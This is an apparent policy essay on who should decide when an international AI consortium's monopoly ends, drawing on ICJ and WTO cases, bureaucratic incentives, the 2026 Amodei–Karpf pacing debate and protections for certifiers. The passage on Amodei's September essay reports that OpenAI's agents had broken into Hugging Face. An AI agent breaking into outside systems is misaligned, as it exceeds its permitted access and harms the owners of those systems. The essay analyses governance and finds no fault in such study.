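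In 1994, the whaling commission made whaling conditional on inspection rules but left those rules to members who could gain from never finishing them. Members of the consortium could likewise agree that outside development was safe in principle, then argue for decades about how to inspect it. To prevent this, the treaty should contain the inspection rules from the start or name a body that can complete them by a fixed date if the members have not.

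## Could an international court decide?

When members of the whaling commission could not agree whether Japan's Antarctic hunt was really research, Australia took the question to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. An AI treaty could use a court in two ways. A deciding court would rule on whether the condition for opening had been met, which would make it the certifier. A reviewing court would leave that decision to a panel, an official or a vote, and check only whether the decision-maker had followed its mandate.

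### What a court needs before it can rule

Either kind of court needs the consent of the states it judges. A government can consent in advance by filing a general declaration, as Australia and Japan had both done before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) case *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). But the United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it at the ICJ, and China doesn't have one. An AI treaty would therefore need its own clause sending disputes to a court. States can still disagree about which disputes a declaration covers. Japan argued that a reservation about maritime boundaries in Australia's declaration excluded the whaling dispute. The judges unanimously rejected this argument, but only in their final judgment, almost four years after Australia filed the case.

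Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice, so a company shut out of AI development could not sue there, and nobody could sue the consortium itself. The treaty could set up a special tribunal instead. The law of the sea has one for deep-sea mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, where mining contractors can bring cases against the International Seabed Authority. The Chamber can only review the Authority's decisions and may not substitute its own discretion for the Authority's.

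A court that decides when the monopoly ends also needs a legal test that judges can apply. If the treaty ended exclusivity once outside development was "acceptably safe", the judges would have to choose how much risk the world should accept. If it set a numerical limit on risk instead, they would have to decide a question of fact, though a very hard one. A court that only reviews the certifier's decision mainly needs a clear description of what the certifier was supposed to do.

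### Two pulp mills on the River Uruguay

Judges also need evidence they can understand. In 2006 Argentina took Uruguay to the ICJ over two pulp mills on the river between them. A 1975 treaty required each country to tell the other about such projects and to prevent pollution. In April 2010 the Court held that Uruguay had failed to notify and inform Argentina but had not broken its duties on pollution.

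In *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010), the two judges agreed with the majority about the failure to notify. On pollution, they sided with neither the majority nor Argentina, because they thought the majority had handled the science too badly to support any conclusion. Scientists had addressed the Court as members of each side's legal team, so nobody could cross-examine them. Judges could not work out by themselves whether a two-dimensional or three-dimensional model better described the river, or what chain of causes led to an algal bloom.

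In 2010 the Court could have called the scientists as witnesses or appointed its own experts, as it did in the 1940s when it asked three naval experts whether Albania could have seen ships laying mines off its coast. It did neither, and relied on the ordinary rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it. Yusuf also thought that an expert report would have given both countries more confidence in the result (*Declaration of Judge Yusuf*). Al-Khasawneh and Simma were equally critical of what they called "experts fantômes", the specialists the Court had sometimes consulted without telling the parties.

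A court's decision on an opening would depend heavily on who bore the burden of proof. Any gap in the evidence would favour opening if an objecting state had to prove that outside development was dangerous, but would favour waiting if the certifier had to justify its approval.

The 1975 treaty also came close to giving a court the power to decide. If the two countries disagreed about whether a planned project might significantly harm the river, the dispute went to the ICJ. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma read this as making the Court the first to judge a technical risk, before construction began. They said almost all the other judges treated the case as an ordinary dispute about past breaches. The majority also held that Uruguay could start building once the negotiation period had ended, without waiting for a ruling. To make companies wait for the court's ruling, an AI treaty would have to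 require it explicitly.

### Scientists under cross-examination

The Court handled the experts better in the whaling case. Japan's permits were lawful only if they were "for purposes of scientific research". Under a programme that began in 2005, Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The Court collected written statements from three scientists, two chosen by Australia and one by Japan, and let each side reply to the other's experts. At the hearings, the opposing lawyers cross-examined all three, and several judges also asked questions.

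This exposed weaknesses that might have stayed hidden in rival reports. Experts from both sides agreed that Japan had not been transparent about how it chose the number of minke whales. Japan's own expert conceded that the programme could work more closely with other Japanese research institutes.

The two governments also argued about the standard of review, meaning how closely a court re-examines another body's decision. Japan first said that the judges could ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted a stricter test of whether the decision was objectively reasonable. The Court asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and expected Japan to explain the basis for its permits. The Court declined to settle "matters of scientific or whaling policy".

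The judges found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. By Japan's own calculations, its samples of fin whales and humpbacks were too small to provide the information it wanted. Japan then killed no humpbacks and few fin whales, but did not revise its aims or methods. The judges could see that the plan didn't fit its purpose without deciding how many whales a good study would need.

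Australia also complained that Japan had not submitted its permits properly for scientific review. It lost on that point by thirteen votes to three, even though the court found the programme itself unreasonable. In the case over Uruguay's mills, the court found that Uruguay had breached only its procedural obligations, and Argentina got no more than a formal declaration of that breach. If an AI treaty allowed only procedural review, a certifier could approve an opening on evidence as poor as Japan's, provided it submitted the paperwork on time.

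*The ICJ Whaling Case*, a law journal article, criticises the Court for borrowing its test from trade law and for implicitly adopting a definition of science while denying it. The criticism is fair and would also apply to AI, because judges who ask whether a safety finding is reasonable need some idea of what a competent safety test looks like.

### The beef hormones dispute

This trade law comes from a long dispute over beef. The European Communities, now part of the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require such a ban to rest on a risk assessment. The Europeans lost the case in 1998, and the United States and Canada imposed trade sanctions. In 2003 the Europeans adopted a new directive, based on new studies, and argued that the sanctions should end. A WTO panel, which hears cases first, rejected the studies, but the WTO's Appellate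 Body reversed that decision in 2008.

The WTO's appeal report, *United States* (2008), explains that a panel should ask whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support a government's risk assessment, and must not ask whether the assessment is correct. The scientists behind it may be in the minority, as long as they are qualified and respected. The panel in this case had instead surveyed six experts and tended to follow either the majority or whoever gave the most specific and best-supported answer.

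The Appellate Body also objected to two of the experts. Both had helped write the international assessments that the European studies disputed, and the panel had asked them to judge those studies. One answered 59 of the 62 written questions, and the other answered 45. The Appellate Body accepted that they were highly qualified but ruled that consulting them had been unfair to the Europeans.

The United States and Canada protested that this would seriously limit the number of recognised scientists whom panels could consult, according to the WTO (2008). They had a point, since the panel had found only six available specialists with extensive experience of risk analysis, and at least one party had objected to each of them. The shortage would be worse under an AI monopoly, because most people with recent experience of frontier models would have worked for the consortium. A court could still hear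 these people as witnesses, subject to cross-examination by the other side, and choose its own advisers from elsewhere.

After finding so many errors, the Appellate Body said it could not decide whether the new ban was lawful, and recommended fresh proceedings. More than ten years after the first ruling, the main question was still open. The United States and the Europeans settled the matter in 2009 with a deal on beef imports. A court that overturns a certifier's finding could also leave the question undecided, so the treaty should specify that exclusivity continues until there is a new finding.

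### Reasonable, correct or procedurally proper?

Suppose a treaty allows an opening if the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000. A panel estimates the chance at one in 2,000 and approves the opening. It has followed all the rules, but it used a method that most specialists reject and a respected minority defends. The majority's method would give an estimate of one in 500.

| Standard of review | What the court asks | Result |
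|---|---|---|
| Procedurally proper | Did the panel run the required tests, disclose its members' interests and vote as the treaty requires? | The opening stands |
| Reasonable | Do coherent reasoning and respectable evidence support the estimate of one in 2,000? | The opening stands |
| Correct | Is the chance really below one in 1,000? | The opening fails, if the judges trust the majority's method |

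Suppose the panel tested only models a tenth as large as those outsiders plan to build, and never explained why the results would apply to the larger ones. A court reviewing only the procedure would still approve the opening, but a court reviewing for reasonableness should stop it, for much the same reason that Japan lost.

A court that reviews for correctness has to work out the right answer itself, so in practice it becomes a deciding court. This helps only if the judges are good at finding that answer. Suppose the panel approves 90% of safe openings and 10% of unsafe ones. Judges who understood nothing and overturned half of all approvals at random would cut these rates to 45% and 5%. Judges who asked only whether each approval was reasonable might overturn 40% of the unsafe approvals and 5% of the safe ones. The rates would then be 85.5% and 6%, a much better result.

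The WTO's version of reasonableness, however, would give little protection against a reckless panel. It lets governments be more careful than others by relying on a worried minority of scientists. In a decision to open, the same leniency would protect a certifier that relied on an optimistic minority. If the panel in the example had refused to open because of the estimate of one in 500, that would have been reasonable too, so the court would uphold either decision.

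A treaty could let a refusal stand if respectable evidence supported it, but require an approval to also hold up under the method that most specialists use. This would delay some safe openings and make it easier for a certifier to refuse forever, so the treaty would still need to make the certifier reconsider at fixed intervals.

### When nobody disputes the science

The ICJ had a much easier task in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked what duties states have to protect the climate and what follows if they breach them. The participants agreed that reports by the UN's climate panel were the best science available, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*, and the Court could call the human cause of rising greenhouse gas levels "scientifically established". The opinion was unanimous (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report,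 23 July 2025*).

The judges had also met the climate panel's chair and eight other scientists in November 2024, which Carbon Brief's *ICJ* describes as unusual. The Court held the meeting in private but announced it, so the scientists were not "phantom experts" consulted without disclosure.

Governments would have found it awkward to dispute the climate science, since they had approved the climate panel's summaries themselves. Frontier AI has no comparable body of agreed findings. Advisory opinions are also not binding. If researchers agreed that outside development was safe, a court would be most useful against a certifier that ignored them, as the whaling commission ignored its unanimous scientists in 1993. Judges could then call the certifier's refusal unreasonable without resolving a scientific dispute.

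### Delay and secret evidence

| Case | Began | Decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulp mills, ICJ | May 2006 | April 2010 | Almost 4 years |
| Whaling, ICJ | May 2010 | March 2014 | 3 years and 10 months |
| Climate opinion, ICJ | March 2023 | July 2025 | 2 years and 4 months |
| Hormones, WTO appeal only | May 2008 | October 2008 | 4½ months |

One of the two pulp mills started operating in November 2007, more than two years before the judgment. Once the monopoly is opened to outsiders, they could likewise be training models long before a court working at this pace ruled that they should not have started.

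The treaty could suspend the opening until the court has ruled, but a member that profited from the monopoly could then gain almost four years by filing a weak case. The treaty would therefore need a deadline for the court as well, perhaps six months. The hormones appeal took 140 days, which suggests that six months is realistic for a reviewing court that gets a complete record and doesn't have to gather the facts, although the appeal overran the 90 days that WTO rules allow. A deciding court would probably need much longer. If the judges missed the deadline, extending the suspension once, for a short period, would be safer than letting the opening proceed by default.

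The need for secrecy makes it harder for a court to be quick and fair. In the whaling case, the ICJ published the written arguments and the experts' statements when the hearings opened. The evidence in a case about opening up AI development might include ways to break a model's safeguards or details of how the consortium trains its systems, and publishing it could spread the knowledge that the treaty was meant to restrict.

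Governments also withhold evidence from courts. In the 1940s case about the mines off Albania, Britain cited secrecy in refusing to hand over naval orders, and the ICJ didn't hold the refusal against it. A consortium with the same freedom could show the judges only favourable test results. Closed hearings would help, if each side had lawyers and experts with security clearance who could see all the evidence. If the consortium still withheld a test result, the judges should be able to assume it was unfavourable.

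### How powerful states escape a court

After Japan lost in 2014, it obeyed the ICJ's order to stop its Antarctic whaling programme and cancelled the hunt for one season. In late 2015 it began a new research programme, with a quota of 333 minke whales a year. By then it had changed its declaration to the ICJ so that other countries could no longer sue it there over whales or fish, including over the new programme.

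The ICJ cannot enforce its judgments. A winning state can ask the UN Security Council for help, but the United States and China both have a veto there. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that called for compliance with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it. If either country broke an AI ruling, the other members would have to rely on persuasion or their own sanctions.

A powerful state can also leave a court without judges. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear an appeal. WTO members make appointments by consensus, so the United States could block them all, and from December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) argues that the body had not followed the rules WTO members agreed. *The World Trade Organization's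 (WTO's) Appellate Body*, from the Congressional Research Service, reports that other WTO members shared some of these concerns, while the body's defenders pointed to vague treaty texts and a lack of resources.

Without a working Appellate Body, a government that lost before a panel could appeal and leave the case unresolved. The EU, China and others set up a substitute among themselves in 2020, but the United States did not join.

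Under an AI treaty, a state could preserve the monopoly by blocking appointments until the court was empty, if ending the monopoly required the court's approval. If the monopoly would end unless the court prevented this, an empty court would remove that check. Judges should therefore stay in office until replaced, and a majority of members should be enough to appoint a successor.

### Judges without a stake in the monopoly

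The best argument for a court is that its judges have nothing to gain from either outcome, unlike the member states, the consortium and many AI experts. A judge with a fixed term earns the same salary whether or not the monopoly ends.

In the whaling case, the Japanese judge and the judge Australia had appointed for the case each sided with their own country on every point that divided the Court. But Japan would still have lost by eleven to three without those two votes.

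Impartiality doesn't make judges good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which is a strong reason to prefer a reviewing court. Impartiality matters more for questions lawyers already know how to answer, such as whether an expert was judging their own work. The hormones panel saw no such problem, but the Appellate Body did.

A reviewing court could also deal with a certifier that never reaches a decision. If the consortium kept postponing the tests, or a panel refused to publish its finding, judges could order that body to act within ninety days without knowing whether AI was safe. The order would not decide the outcome, so states that disagreed about ending the monopoly might still accept it.

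## Can the consortium's own leaders and staff be trusted to decide?

Unlike judges, who would have nothing to gain from either outcome, the consortium's leaders and staff would have a great deal to gain or lose. The main argument for letting them decide is that they would know more about frontier AI than anyone else.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) studies a similar body, a single AGI project run by the US government. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical teams to learn of any danger first, because they work directly with the models. Insiders may also see further ahead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that developers could tell early where AI was heading, while people who looked only at its abilities at the time thought it was something like the latest consumer app.

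Insiders can also act fast. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to warn the president of urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Speed is a good reason to let staff pause the consortium's own work, because a training run may have to be stopped the same day. But it hardly justifies letting them end exclusivity, since that decision can wait for a few weeks of meetings.

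The consortium's leaders and staff would also know only part of what they need to make this decision. Staff would understand the consortium's models very well, but the risk of ending the monopoly depends on what dozens of outside companies would do, some with weaker security and less patient managers.

Hastings-Woodhouse would not rely on the project's managers alone, even for internal decisions. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks would not also measure them. Staff could send objections through a channel that had to resolve them, and a surrogate would argue for the staff to keep them anonymous.

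### Reasons to delay and reasons to hurry

Ending the monopoly would leave the consortium's director running one of several frontier laboratories instead of the only one in the world. Members might cut the budget once they could buy frontier AI elsewhere, and some of the staff would lose their jobs. The consortium would also lose some of its secrecy, because outsiders who repeated its work might find its old mistakes.

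Fear of blame also gives the director a reason to refuse an opening. If the director approves one and it goes badly, everyone will know who approved it. But if the director refuses and outsiders would have found a cure for some disease, nobody can name the patients who died waiting. Economists have long made the same complaint about the officials who approve new medicines.

Other people inside the consortium would want to hurry the opening. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei*, mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and eight- or nine-figure offers to top engineers. A consortium that paid civil service salaries would employ many people who could earn far more after an opening. A director near the end of a term might want to be remembered for making AI safe. If the opening also turned the consortium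 into an ordinary company, as eventually happened to Intelsat, its investors could sell their shares on the open market. The host government might expect its own companies to win an open race, and it would control the consortium's power supply and foreign researchers' visas.

Fairly small personal stakes can change the decision. Suppose a director values the credit for a successful opening at 1 and the disgrace of a catastrophic one at −999. If p is the chance of catastrophe, opening pays for the director when

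(1 − p) × 1 > p × 999,

which means when p is below one in 1,000. Now suppose a company promises the director a job worth 9 after a successful opening. The acceptable risk rises to 10 in 1,009, or about one in 100. If the opening would instead cost the director a post worth 1, no risk is low enough, because the director would lose 1 for certain and gain at most 1. The job offer makes the director about ten times as tolerant of risk, but the threat to the post rules out an opening altogether.

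Real directors don't calculate like this, and many care about other people. A director who valued the world's benefit from an opening at 5 could think the opening worthwhile despite giving up the post, if the risk was low enough.

### Do organisations cling to life?

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known account of officials as selfish in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, the heads of public agencies try to maximize their budgets, since pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with the budget. They often succeed because politicians don't know what the work costs and can't buy it elsewhere. The consortium would fit this model unusually well, as the only supplier of frontier AI and the body best placed to say how much safety work remained.

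The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy disagreed in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). He thought senior officials get little from a bigger budget and often prefer a small agency with interesting work, so they are happy to pass routine tasks to others. If he is right, the consortium's leaders might let outsiders build medical tools or customer service models while keeping the most advanced research for themselves. This partial opening could look generous while leaving the important part of the monopoly in place.

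Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *Death of International Organizations* (2020), found that more than a third of the international organisations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist. Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), studied international economic organisations and classed about half as alive, a tenth as dead and nearly two fifths as "zombies", which keep operating but make little progress towards their goals. Neither study proves that staff kept the surviving organisations going, since governments may find it easier to keep paying a small subscription than to negotiate a closure.

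The UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia is a closer case, because its own officers reported on how soon it could finish. In 2003 the Security Council called on it to complete all its work in 2010, and the tribunal's president and prosecutor then had to report on progress every six months. It closed at the end of 2017, seven years late. Two of its main suspects were in hiding until 2011, which explains at least some of the delay without assuming that the tribunal was protecting itself. Many of the staff left early for more secure jobs, and the tribunal's leaders complained that the departures were slowing the last trials. An AI consortium with a known end date could likewise lose its safety researchers just when a certifier needed them.

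The US Atomic Energy Commission asked to loosen its own monopoly. From 1946 American law made it the owner of nearly all the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. In 1953 the commission recommended letting private groups own and run power reactors, and Congress allowed this the following year. The commission gave up fairly little, since it kept the weapons work and gained the job of licensing and promoting the private plants. Critics later complained that it could not properly do both the licensing and the promoting, and Congress split it up in 1974. The consortium's staff might also be more willing to open AI development to others if they expected to inspect the new developers afterwards, although they would then have a stake in opening it.

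There is also more direct evidence that people who build AI care about more than their pay. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that over 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost them money, which makes their concern more credible. In a consortium, however, a warning about outside developers would protect the jobs of the people who gave it, so members would find it much harder to tell whether the warning was sincere or selfish.

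Sincere people can also hold on to power. In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander opposes the policy "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) and defends a backup plan in case governments never agree on a global pause. Under the plan, companies that take safety seriously would get as far ahead as possible, pause together, and use their lead for safety research. They would release superintelligence at the last possible moment before less careful rivals caught up, so the people inside these companies would choose the moment for everyone else. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as an openly domineering plan, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys".

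Alexander's plan is designed for a race, but a consortium with exclusivity would have no rival to force it to act. Even honest staff who had taken no bribes could find fault with every outsider for decades if they believed that only they could be trusted.

### The consortium holds the evidence

Choosing a different certifier would not fully solve the problem, because a panel, a court or a group of governments would still have to ask the consortium for most of the evidence.

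Suppose a panel wants to know whether the consortium's safety methods would work if outsiders used them. Each test passes 90% of the time if an opening would be safe and 60% if it would be unsafe, and the tests are independent. The panel approves an opening if it sees three passes and no failures. In one version, the consortium runs only the three tests the panel chose in advance. In the other, it runs ten and chooses which three results to show the panel.

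| | Panel fixes three tests | Consortium picks three results out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe opening passes, if the consortium wants to open | 22% | 99% |
| Safe opening fails, if the consortium wants to delay | 27% | 65% |

Every result in the second column is genuine. Among ten tests, a consortium in a hurry to open can nearly always find three passes even when opening is unsafe, and one that wants to delay can usually find a failure even when opening is safe.

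The panel could protect itself by demanding all ten results, but only if it knew the consortium had run ten tests. Members could require the consortium to register every test before running it. Even then, staff might try tests informally first and register only those whose results they could already guess.

The panel can assume, as a court might, that a withheld result was unfavourable to the party that withheld it only if everyone knows which side that party is on. The consortium's leaders might privately want a delay while its engineers want an opening, so the panel might not know whether a missing test would have shown that the safeguards failed or held.

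Outsiders can now compare companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anyone who doubts the figure can look for similar evidence at OpenAI or Google. A monopoly would leave no second laboratory for comparison unless members ran two separate ones inside the consortium. That would cost more and might bring back some of the race, but each laboratory would have a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

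Rules meant to keep the consortium's methods secret would also let it hide embarrassing results. The certifier might have to check the consortium's evidence with the consortium's own models, because no other tool would be good enough.

### Amodei and Karpf on who should set the pace

In 2026 AI companies had a public argument about a related question, which is who should decide how fast private developers move.

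On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. Since roughly that summer, AI had been getting better at building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

His plan had three steps, with different people in charge of each. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would support this because some forms of coordination are legally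 difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Karpf replied five days later. He accepted that Amodei was sincere and agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he thought a company should not shape the rules it will have to follow, however good its leader's intentions, because it will favour rules that suit it. Anthropic wanted governments to impose testing practices that it already used. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf added in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

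Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that banks listen to them because of the threat of large fines. He also doubted that evaluators inside a much richer company would stay independent of it. Landemore and Tang (2026), who want a global citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development, raise a related problem in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. If the laboratories hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, a favourable report won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

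Critics on the right had a similar suspicion. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to drug companies that design the approval process for cheap copies of their own medicines and make it too expensive for anyone to use. The analogy fits the consortium better than it fits Anthropic, because consortium leaders who wrote the safety test for outsiders would be setting the entry requirements for their own competitors.

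On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A draft Senate bill that month would have let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), though it would also have overridden state laws on AI.

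Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, gave governments a much larger role. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the main proposals. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because one defecting company could endanger the public.

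This answers much of Karpf's criticism. Karpf wrote that Amodei wanted to trust the industry to regulate itself. That was already a little unfair in September, when Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and it is hard to defend after the second essay. But Karpf's other point still stands, because a company is still proposing what the law should say, and until Congress passes a law, Anthropic's restraint is voluntary.

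Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, which is a long delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. However, Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

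Amodei suggested that the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times takes this as a sign of investor pressure. Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement much, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% that morning. A fairer explanation for the shorter wait is that a company that waits alone falls behind, whereas a law would hold everyone back equally. Either way, the public got about a fifth of the delay that Amodei thought right, which is a strong argument for having someone else decide.

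In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. He argues that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has to believe that careful work can make AI safe enough, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that careful work couldn't do this, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion have built their careers on the belief that it can. A consortium's director would be in much the same position when judging whether a monopoly was still needed.

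### A company in a race and a consortium without rivals

A monopoly would remove its leaders' best excuse for moving too fast. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, quotes a leading AI company's promise that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers did so "in a verifiable manner". A monopoly would meet that condition from the start if its members could detect cheating. Its leaders could stop a dangerous training run without losing the lead, and they could keep to Amodei's full 90 days. They would probably deserve more trust than the head of a company on the pace of their own work.

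The consortium's leaders and staff would deserve less trust on when to end its exclusivity. Anthropic loses ground to OpenAI and Google when it waits, so its waiting is some evidence of good faith. A consortium that refused to end its exclusivity would keep its budget and power while the losses fell on other people. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore weak evidence of how its staff would behave with a legal monopoly. The consortium would make a comparable sacrifice if it licensed an outside laboratory to compete with it, or published evidence that outsiders no longer needed its protection.

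The consortium would also be harder to control than a company. Congress can fine Anthropic or pass a law it opposes, but the consortium would answer only to its member states, some of which would share its profits. Researchers who lose confidence in Anthropic can move to another frontier company and talk to journalists. Under exclusivity, the consortium's researchers could not legally do the same work elsewhere, and the secrecy rules might still bind them after they left.

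In 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission recommended loosening its own monopoly. Its members knew enough to make the case, but Congress made the decision. The consortium's leaders could likewise recommend an opening and explain the evidence for it, but their refusal should not be enough to stop one.

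## How can a certifying body be protected from pressure?

The consortium's leaders can still influence the decision after it passes to a certifying body, and member governments then have someone new to pressure. Governments can refuse to reappoint a panel member, dismiss an official or withhold funding, all within weeks of hearing that a finding will go against them. The consortium usually exerts influence more slowly, through the data it supplies and its professional ties to panel members.

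A rule that blocks one kind of pressure can make the other worse. Long terms protect panel members from governments but also give the consortium's staff more years to befriend them.

### Who appoints, and for how long?

If one government or the consortium picks the whole panel, the other protections hardly matter, because it can choose people who already agree with it. A treaty could split the choice, for example by having scientific academies propose three names for each seat and member states pick one. The states could still leave seats empty, as happened at the WTO, so panel members should stay in office until their successors take over.

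Staggered terms slow a takeover of the certifying body. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a coalition that controlled every appointment would need five years to choose a majority. If all nine served three-year terms that ended on the same day, the coalition could replace everyone within three years. The US Federal Reserve staggers the 14-year terms of its seven governors so that one ends every two years, but governors often leave early, which gives a president extra seats to fill.

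The terms should also be non-renewable, since a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. But in a fast-moving field, a member's expertise can become outdated during a long term. An expert who started a nine-year term in December 2017 would have taken office before OpenAI released its first GPT model and would serve until December 2026.

Two studies of Western European regulators suggest that legal independence helps but makes appointments more political. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) used data on the appointment of agency heads to estimate how independent each agency was in practice. Agencies with more legal independence also had more in practice, although the rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a change mattered too. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about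 700 top appointments at more than 100 regulators in sixteen countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job at agencies with more legal independence. Presumably, a minister who can't give an agency orders has more reason to put an ally in charge of it.

### The evidence from central banks

Economists have studied independence more in central banks than in any other institution. Politicians facing an election often want low interest rates, so a bank they can't control should keep inflation lower. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their economies did no worse.

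Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries. Legal independence was associated with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where turnover among governors was a better guide to inflation. A fixed term in the statute therefore gives little protection if governors keep leaving before it ends.

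These are correlations, and something else may be the cause. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial industry lobbies for both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the law might do little. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) found in data on 137 countries that high inflation makes central bank governors more likely to lose their jobs, so the turnover is partly a result of inflation. Independence clauses still seem worth having in an AI treaty, but they will probably work only as long as some powerful members want them to.

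### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. Two years earlier, its members had reappointed him by acclamation to a second four-year term, a year before his first ended.

The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* recounts that the United States first asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and eighteen abstained, so it fell short of the required two thirds of all members. The United States then obtained a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a vote. On 22 April 2002 the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

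The difference between the two voting rules decided the outcome. An abstention on the Council worked like a vote against, whereas the Conference counted only the states that voted yes or no. If the motion had needed two thirds of the 98 states that voted or abstained, it would have fallen 18 votes short of the required 66. A treaty that protects a certifier from removal should therefore count abstentions as votes to keep the certifier.

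The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that Washington really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have led to inspections there before the 2003 invasion. He also told the tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations, that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions. The tribunal made no finding on that threat, but it concluded that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at American insistence.

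The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that no employment tribunal could judge. The Administrative Tribunal set the dismissal aside. It found the stated reasons "extremely vague" and said Bustani had no chance to defend himself before an impartial body. It reasoned that if members could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, its officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". It added that only grave misconduct might justify an early removal, and that a fair hearing would have to come first.

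The tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani his remaining salary up to May 2005, about three years' pay, and 50,000 euros for the harm to him personally. But it announced its ruling almost fifteen months after the dismissal, and he did not ask for his job back, so the ruling did not reverse his removal. A government that wanted an AI certifier removed before a decision would consider that compensation a low price.

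A treaty should keep the certifier in office unless a tribunal finds misconduct. If an accusation is too serious for the certifier to keep working while the tribunal decides, a deputy could take over the daily work but have no power to approve an opening.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

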